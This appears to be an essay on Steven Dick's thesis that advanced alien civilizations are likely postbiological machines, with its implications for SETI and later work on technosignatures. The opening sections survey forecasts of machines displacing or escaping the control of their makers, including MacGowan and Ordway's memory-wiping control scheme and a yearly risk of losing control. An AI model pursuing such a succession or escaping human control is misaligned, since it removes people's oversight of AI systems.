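Dick uses forecasts about our own planet as evidence that machines will overtake their makers. The worry dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote that machines were gaining ground on people, who were becoming more subservient to them every day. In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway warned that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must accept complete domination by them. The only way they saw to prevent this was to keep the automata well below their makers in intellect and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals.

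Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would become as complex as human beings within a century and would then displace them. He compared this to a change that may have happened early in the history of life, when RNA or DNA took over from a more primitive genetic system such as clay. Moravec welcomed the prospect and thought people could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants.

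The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a gentler takeover in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which people would willingly have their brains scanned and go on living as software. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1994 that "in about thirty-odd years" it should be possible to make a machine at least as intelligent as a human. He did not necessarily foresee a takeover, and believed that such machines would improve our lives.

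These forecasts all require strong AI, which Dick defines as machines functionally equal or superior to human intelligence. He lists it among his assumptions in 2008. In 2003 he had argued that strong AI will "prove increasingly true" in proportion to the time available to develop it, and that extraterrestrials have already had that time. More time helps only if such machines are possible. But Dick's functional definition avoids the best-known objection, Searle's Chinese room, because that objection is about understanding, and a machine could lack understanding and still do everything a person does.

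The premise looks much more plausible in late 2026 than it did in 2003. Machines now do a good deal of work that used to require human intelligence, though they don't yet match people at everything. Tipler's thirty-odd years only began to run out around 2024, and his forecast has held up well.

Machines could surpass their makers without replacing them, though. Universe Today summarizes Dick's argument as the observation that ever better tools eventually lead to an AI that surpasses the species that built it. The forecasters Dick cites agree that machines will become very capable but disagree about what will then happen to people. If Tipler is right, humans might live for a long time alongside much smarter machines that help them. It is unclear whether Dick would call such a civilization biological, hybrid or postbiological, since that depends on whether he would classify it by who is most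 intelligent or by who is in charge.

The long timescales in Dick's scenario do support his argument here. If a civilization had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing control of its machines, the chance of losing it at some point within a thousand years would be about 63 percent. The yearly risk used here is only illustrative, and it might fall as the makers gained experience. But a species that wants to stay in charge has to succeed every year over the very long period Dick's scenario allows.

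### What becomes of humanity

Dick's view of humanity's future changed between 2000 and 2003. In *Cosmic Humanity*, he expected people to spread to the stars over the next thousand years. The long journeys would lead them to alter their own genome, perhaps even using alien genes, so the travellers might be a successor species engineered for the trip. He mentioned robotic intelligence only as one of several new technologies that would affect the details, and he thought interstellar travellers would still struggle with the same problems of human nature. He did allow in one passage that if a galaxy had no other intelligence in it, its history might be that of the human race's "genetic or robotic descendants".

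Three years later, Dick had come to expect that humanity's main descendants would be robots, after a transitional period of cyborgs and genetically engineered humans. He wrote that his earlier idea of an interstellar humanity remains valid if "humanity" includes our artificial progeny.

Under this wider definition, humanity would not end if biological human beings disappeared. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the machines inherit. Kurzweil's software people would have the memories and characters of particular human beings, while Moravec's robots might have only our knowledge. Dick does not say which kind of descent he means or how much like us a machine must be to count as human.

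Dick ended the 2000 essay with a plea for each of us to do what we can to prevent the destruction of *Homo sapiens*, even though it might be only a blip in cosmic evolution. He was thinking of self-inflicted disasters, and named atomic weapons and genetic engineering as dangers. The 2003 paper has no similar plea about replacement by machines.

Dick considers whether people will refuse a machine future, and grants that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate moral resistance to it. He remarks that the American dispute over abortion is minor compared with replacing the species. He also cites Francis Fukuyama, who argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature. Dick replies that such objections leave out cultural evolution and may lose their force in the longer term "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself".

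This reply is circular. If people refuse to build their successors, that is evidence against the principle, so Dick cannot use the principle to predict that the refusal will fade. Moral restraints are also products of cultural evolution, and some of them grow stronger with time. Slavery was profitable and nearly universal for thousands of years, yet every country has now outlawed it. A better argument for Dick's conclusion is that a single defector is enough to break a ban on superior machines.

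Dick is more guarded about how postbiologicals would behave. They would be effectively immortal and could do great good or evil over a far larger domain than any biological species. The Intelligence Principle implies that they would seek more knowledge, but not what they would do with it. Dick calls that a value question, as it is for humans. He illustrates the possibilities with science fiction. In Isaac Asimov's novels, some robots travel the galaxy trying to influence events for the better, under laws that require them to obey people and forbid them to let humanity come to harm. In Fred Saberhagen's stories, the Berserkers are nearly sentient machines whose single directive is to seek out and destroy life. Dick suggests that a machine could acquire such purposes from its makers' programming or through its own evolution.

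Dick does not ask whether laws like Asimov's could be built into a real machine, or whether such laws would survive many generations of self-improvement. MacGowan and Ordway did describe a method of control, but it required deliberately leaving machine intelligence unimproved, and the Intelligence Principle implies that no society would do this for long. Dick forecasts a succession and offers no programme for preventing or controlling it. He does call for research, and in 2006 he invited SETI scientists, social scientists and AI experts to examine the strengths and weaknesses of the idea.

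The succession might not end with the first machines. In 2003 Dick expected postbiologicals to go on evolving culturally, but his 2008 list ends with the opposite assumption. In the 2003 paper he mentioned the biophysicist Harold Morowitz's suggestion that "spirit" might emerge as a stage beyond AI, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which humans and other civilizations together build a mind without a body. If the 2003 view is right, humanity's machine heirs would face the same pressure to improve on themselves, and MacGowan and Ordway's warning would apply to them as soon as they built something cleverer than themselves.

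## What machine intelligence would mean for SETI

If most old civilizations are machines, SETI researchers may be looking for the wrong kind of alien. Dick thinks some general traits of postbiologicals are fairly safe to assume, though he does not try to describe what they look like. They would be modular, so they could repair and upgrade themselves part by part. Each machine would pass all its knowledge to its successor, so that knowledge, the most important thing about it, would be effectively immortal. They would also tolerate vacuum, radiation, acceleration and extreme temperatures far better than living bodies do.

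### Dick's four consequences

The traits of machine intelligence affect where SETI should search. Machines that need no air or liquid water have no reason to stay on planets around Sun-like stars, or on any planet, and Dick suspects they would prefer to live elsewhere. They might roam the galaxy as self-reproducing probes, or as messenger probes of the kind the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960.

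Dick also expects the machines to talk to each other, with humans at best listening in. Shklovskii and Sagan had noticed that radio conversation between the stars is unsatisfactory for creatures that live for decades but much more interesting for very long-lived ones, though they did not draw Dick's conclusion. Nobody would be aiming these signals at Earth, so they would be harder to detect than a deliberate beacon, and the best frequencies to search might be different.

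Machines that want knowledge would probably rather receive messages than send them, at least with young species like ours. Dick therefore wants researchers to put more effort into composing messages and to ask how to represent ideas for an AI reader. He thinks such a reader might well be curious about human culture, as anthropologists are about human origins, and might be closer than we think. But a machine studying us from nearby would hardly need a special message, since it could pick up our ordinary broadcasts.

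Finally, machine minds may be too different from ours for any communication, though this barrier is probably one-sided. A mind able to study us could presumably write something simple enough for us to read, so its motives may matter more than the gap in ability.

### The dilemma about L

Dick thinks SETI faces a dilemma over L, the lifetime of civilizations. If L is large, there are many civilizations, but they may have evolved beyond our understanding. If L is small, their minds are more like ours, but there are so few that we are unlikely to find any. He considers direct radio contact possible with civilizations under 100 years old and unlikely with those over 1,000.

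The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Suppose that one technological civilization arises in the galaxy each year and that each stays biological for its first 1,000 years. The galaxy would then contain about 1,000 biological civilizations at any time, whether the average lifetime, L, is 10,000 years or a billion. A larger L increases the number of machine civilizations without reducing the number of biological ones.

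If 1,000 civilizations were scattered at random over a disc 100,000 light years wide, the nearest would typically be about 1,400 light years away. On Dick's timetable, the senders would have become machines by the time their signal reached us.

### Silence as evidence

Dick's answer to the Fermi paradox is that biological psychology no longer governs advanced intelligence. We may have heard nothing because machines lack the urge to spread, have no interest in us, or live away from planets and use signals we don't recognize.

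SETI's failure to detect a signal gives Dick's thesis almost no support, because an empty galaxy would be just as silent. If silence is nearly certain under both hypotheses, observing it barely changes the odds between them. Silence is evidence against many nearby civilizations sending us strong signals, but only weak evidence while searches have covered so little.

Detecting a signal would be more informative than finding nothing. A signal from a biological civilization would be surprising if only one civilization in a million were biological, but less so if biological civilizations are more likely to transmit than machines. To test the thesis properly, researchers need a more specific account of what machines would do and where.

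### Migration to the cold

In 2006 Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Robert Bradbury, who worked on designs for star-sized computers, offered such an account in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. They quote Dick's Intelligence Principle and infer from it that advanced civilizations will try to process as much information as they can with the energy they have.

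Physics limits how much that is. The number of bits that a computer can process with energy ΔE at temperature T is at most

$$I_{max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the computing that a civilization gets from the same energy. The ideal place to dump heat is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero.

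Inside the galaxy, starlight keeps solid objects warmer than that. Stars are denser towards the centre, so an object warmed only by starlight is colder the further out it lies. At very large distances the galaxy acts like a point source of light. The intensity of its light falls in proportion to 1/R², where R is the distance, so the object's temperature falls in proportion to 1/√R and the computing per unit of energy rises in proportion to √R.

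Ćirković and Bradbury conclude that advanced civilizations will migrate outwards, partly because the outer galaxy has fewer exploding stars. Its gas also contains more unburnt hydrogen, which a civilization could use much more efficiently than stars do. Migration would stop where matter became too scarce, leaving most advanced civilizations in a ring around the galaxy's edge. Ćirković and Bradbury think the benefits would outweigh the energy used on the journey, because compact machine civilizations could travel slowly and would need energy only to speed up and slow down.

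The formula gives these limits at three temperatures.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Maximum bits per joule |
|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Inside a giant molecular cloud | 10 K | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Cosmic microwave background | 2.7 K | 3.8 × 10²² |

A long migration looks less attractive because a civilization could get most of the benefit of cooling in the dark outskirts of its own planetary system. Cooling a computer from room temperature to 10 K raises the limit on computation per unit of energy thirtyfold, while cooling it further to the cosmic background temperature adds less than a factor of four.

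A computer also has to get rid of its heat. To radiate the Sun's whole output at 10 K, a shell around the Sun would need a radius about 1,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Size would constrain such a machine more than its position in the galaxy.

Ćirković and Bradbury say their hypothesis is testable, and predict that conventional radio searches of nearby stars will find nothing, but an empty galaxy would give the same result. Their better test is to look for signs of large-scale engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, and to search our own galaxy in infrared for the waste heat of large structures. Finding such signs would strongly support the hypothesis, but a failed search would prove little, since they expect these civilizations to be small, efficient and hard to see.

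### City-states and empires

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, develops the idea that machines would lose the urge to expand. He argues that futurists contradict themselves when they explain human behaviour by natural selection but expect postbiological descendants to pursue the same goals. Natural selection gave living things the drive to have many offspring, protect their kin and fill every available niche. Minds that have no genes and can copy themselves at will would have no biological reason to do any of this.

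He contrasts two simplified models. An "empire-state" keeps colonizing new stars, while a "city-state" stays in its home system, perhaps drawing on a few others nearby, and concentrates on efficiency. It could stay even after its star died, because the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy as nuclear fusion releases over the star's life. He adds that colonization would take a lot of resources and destroy alien ecosystems, and that the forces needed to run an empire could easily be turned against its own citizens.

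City-states would also be hard to detect. City lights are visible from space because lamps waste light, and Ćirković reasons that a truly efficient civilization would be almost invisible. It could still watch the rest of the galaxy with tiny probes.

His argument about motives is reasonable but incomplete, because natural selection does not require biology. It works on anything that makes copies of itself with variations, and easy digital copying would probably speed it up. A line of machines that tended to spread would soon outnumber the lines that did not, unless something stopped it. Ćirković mentions one possible check, Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might hold back would-be empires.

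Ćirković's view is also in tension with Dick's Intelligence Principle. Ćirković proposes that the principle could replace biological motives, but the best argument for it is competition, and he expects biological competition to disappear. Without rivals of some kind, machines might stop improving themselves as well as stop expanding.

### Whether postbiologicals would be conscious

The philosopher Susan Schneider also thinks the greatest intelligences may be postbiological. She names Dick among those who share this view in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), an essay first published in 2016. Her book chapter *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017) cites Dick, as well as Ćirković and Bradbury.

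Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic minds is blurred. Nanotechnology might make a creature superintelligent by enhancing its living brain, yet many people would hesitate to call that creature an AI. Engineers might also build a computer entirely from biological materials. Her distinction is a useful correction to Dick, who usually treats "postbiological" and "artificial intelligence" as equivalent.

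She then asks whether such a mind would have conscious experience. Silicon may lack some property of neurons that consciousness needs. Engineers might also avoid making conscious machines, since putting them to work could amount to slavery. And a superintelligence might have no use for consciousness. People need conscious attention mainly for new tasks. For example, an experienced driver hardly notices a familiar road. A mind that had mastered everything could perhaps work without consciousness.

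The argument about mastery is doubtful because a mind that always wants more knowledge will keep meeting new problems. Schneider suggests testing whether silicon can support consciousness by putting chips into parts of the human brain involved in consciousness and seeing whether patients lose any kind of experience. But a chip that perfectly copied the neurons' behaviour would produce the same reports, so a patient's report that nothing was missing would not show that silicon can support consciousness.

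Whether machines are conscious has little effect on whether a telescope could detect them, but it matters greatly to whether a universe full of them would be worth anything. Schneider fears that consciousness may be a brief episode in cosmic history. She also thinks it reckless to send powerful signals into space, since one hostile superintelligence among millions of civilizations could be catastrophic. This conflicts with Dick's interest in composing messages. If machines listen more than they send, as he expects, they are more likely to notice our transmissions, and her warning matters more.

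### A narrow detection window

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, cites four of Dick's publications and proposes another explanation for the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L in the Drake equation with the time during which our present instruments could detect a civilization. He assumes that its technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a lower level, $K_{min}$, and an upper level, $K_{max}$. The length of this detection window is then

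$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{K_{max}}{K_{min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so that period lasts roughly 20 times the doubling time.

| Growth of technology | Doubling time | Detection window |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 years | 2,000 years |
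| Mid-to-late twentieth century | 25 years | 500 years |
| Rapid, with the help of AI | 5 years | 100 years |
| Self-improving machines | About 8 months or less | Under 20 years |

With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the galaxy has about one detectable civilization for every 100 years of the window. That gives about 20 for the slowest growth, one for a window of 100 years, and probably none for self-improving machines. Garrett points out that the main sources of Earth's radio emissions changed within 50 years from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak mobile devices.

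The model clearly shows how rapid progress could hide a civilization, but it assumes that advanced civilizations become harder to detect. That assumption is plausible for stray radio signals but much less so for giant structures, which become easier to see as a civilization uses more energy. Garrett accepts several exceptions. Civilizations that advance slowly stay visible for longer, so searches are more likely to find them, and automatic beacons could keep transmitting for thousands of years after their builders had moved on. Better instruments on Earth would also lengthen the time in which a civilization could be detected.

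### Why machines might expand after all

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher who does not cite Dick, disagrees with the view that rational machines would stay at home. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), he considers civilizations whose AI can run mines, factories and launches in space with little biological help. He argues that interstellar probes then become so cheap and useful that at least some of these civilizations would send them.

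A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. By Ivliev's estimate, a one-square-kilometre solar collector in space could supply this in a few hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach all of the roughly 10,000 stellar systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three others from local materials, there could be millions of probes within a few million years.

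Ivliev thinks the motive would be insurance. A civilization around a single star could lose everything in one disaster, so it would want copies of its knowledge elsewhere. He writes the condition as pV > c, where p is the chance of such a disaster, V the value of surviving it and c the cost of the programme. He is replying to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI would reject galactic expansion driven by prestige. His argument applies equally well against Ćirković's city-states, because it does not depend on a biological urge to spread.

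The probe may be less worthwhile as insurance than Ivliev suggests. His energy estimate covers accelerating the probe but not stopping it at its destination. A 10-kilogram archive would also be a poor backup unless it could rebuild an industry from local rock, and his inequality omits the chance that it would fail.

Ivliev infers from the lack of alien probes here that probably no old civilization within reach of us has passed the threshold. If he is right, Dick's answer to the Fermi paradox is unnecessary, because the machines would be absent rather than uninterested. Dick could still be right that most advanced intelligence is artificial, since that claim is about proportions, not total numbers. But the evidence of absence is weak so far. Ivliev proposes searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive artefacts, and admits that they could be very hard to find. We would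 learn more from a thorough search that found none than from another radio survey that detected no signals.

Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, also proposed that aliens may be machines, without citing Dick. They suggest that computers would prefer cold, dry space to planets, and might sit at Lagrangian points, where the gravity of two larger bodies allows an object to hold its position. The machines might also communicate undetectably by quantum entanglement, they suggest. According to known physics, entanglement cannot carry a message without an ordinary signal, so that part of their explanation fails. Their agreement with Dick adds little evidence for his thesis, since they too extrapolate from the progress of computers on Earth.

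### Radio searches and their alternatives

Djorgovski (2025) writes in *Imagining the Alien* that traditional radio and laser searches assume that aliens want to announce themselves, that they do so with mid-twentieth-century Earth technology, and that we can understand them. He finds this very unlikely, though he respects researchers who do what they can with the tools they have. Ćirković and Bradbury are harsher and call the conventional approach fundamentally flawed.

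There is still a good case for continuing radio searches, because a search needs only one strong transmitter within range and can succeed even if nearly all civilizations have given up radio. Nature very rarely produces narrow-band signals, so they are good evidence of technology. Garrett adds that an advanced AI might build better beacons instead of abandoning them, and he wants new methods to complement radio searches, not replace them.

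Those methods are now a substantial part of the field. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) review proposed signs of technology at every scale from Earth to the edge of the universe, including unintended traces and traces of extinct civilizations. They redefine L as the average lifetime of any detectable sign of technology. This removes much of Dick's dilemma, because astronomers can detect a structure or a source of waste heat without understanding the minds behind it, and a long lifetime only makes detection more likely.

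Searches for waste heat already count against galaxy-wide machine empires, but not against compact city-states. Ivliev cites a survey of infrared data from NASA's WISE telescope that found no obvious case of a civilization using most of its galaxy's starlight. Vidal and colleagues also stress searching for anomalies of any kind, and Djorgovski thinks machine learning could make such searches less dependent on human assumptions. It will be difficult to distinguish unfamiliar technology from unfamiliar natural processes.

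In *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, Likavčan (2026) goes further and questions the division between signs of life and signs of technology, since both are changes that an agent makes to its environment. His approach doesn't require researchers to know whether the agent is biological or a machine, so they can stop assuming that aliens resemble us without accepting that most of them are artificial. He does not cite Dick either.

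The study of alien minds has made less progress. Dick wanted SETI and AI researchers to work together on the nature of intelligence. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that a conference programme had 14 abstracts on technosignatures and only one on intelligence itself. In 2018 a committee on SETI terminology defined intelligence as the ability to engineer technology that astronomers can detect, which would exclude a machine civilization efficient enough to be invisible.
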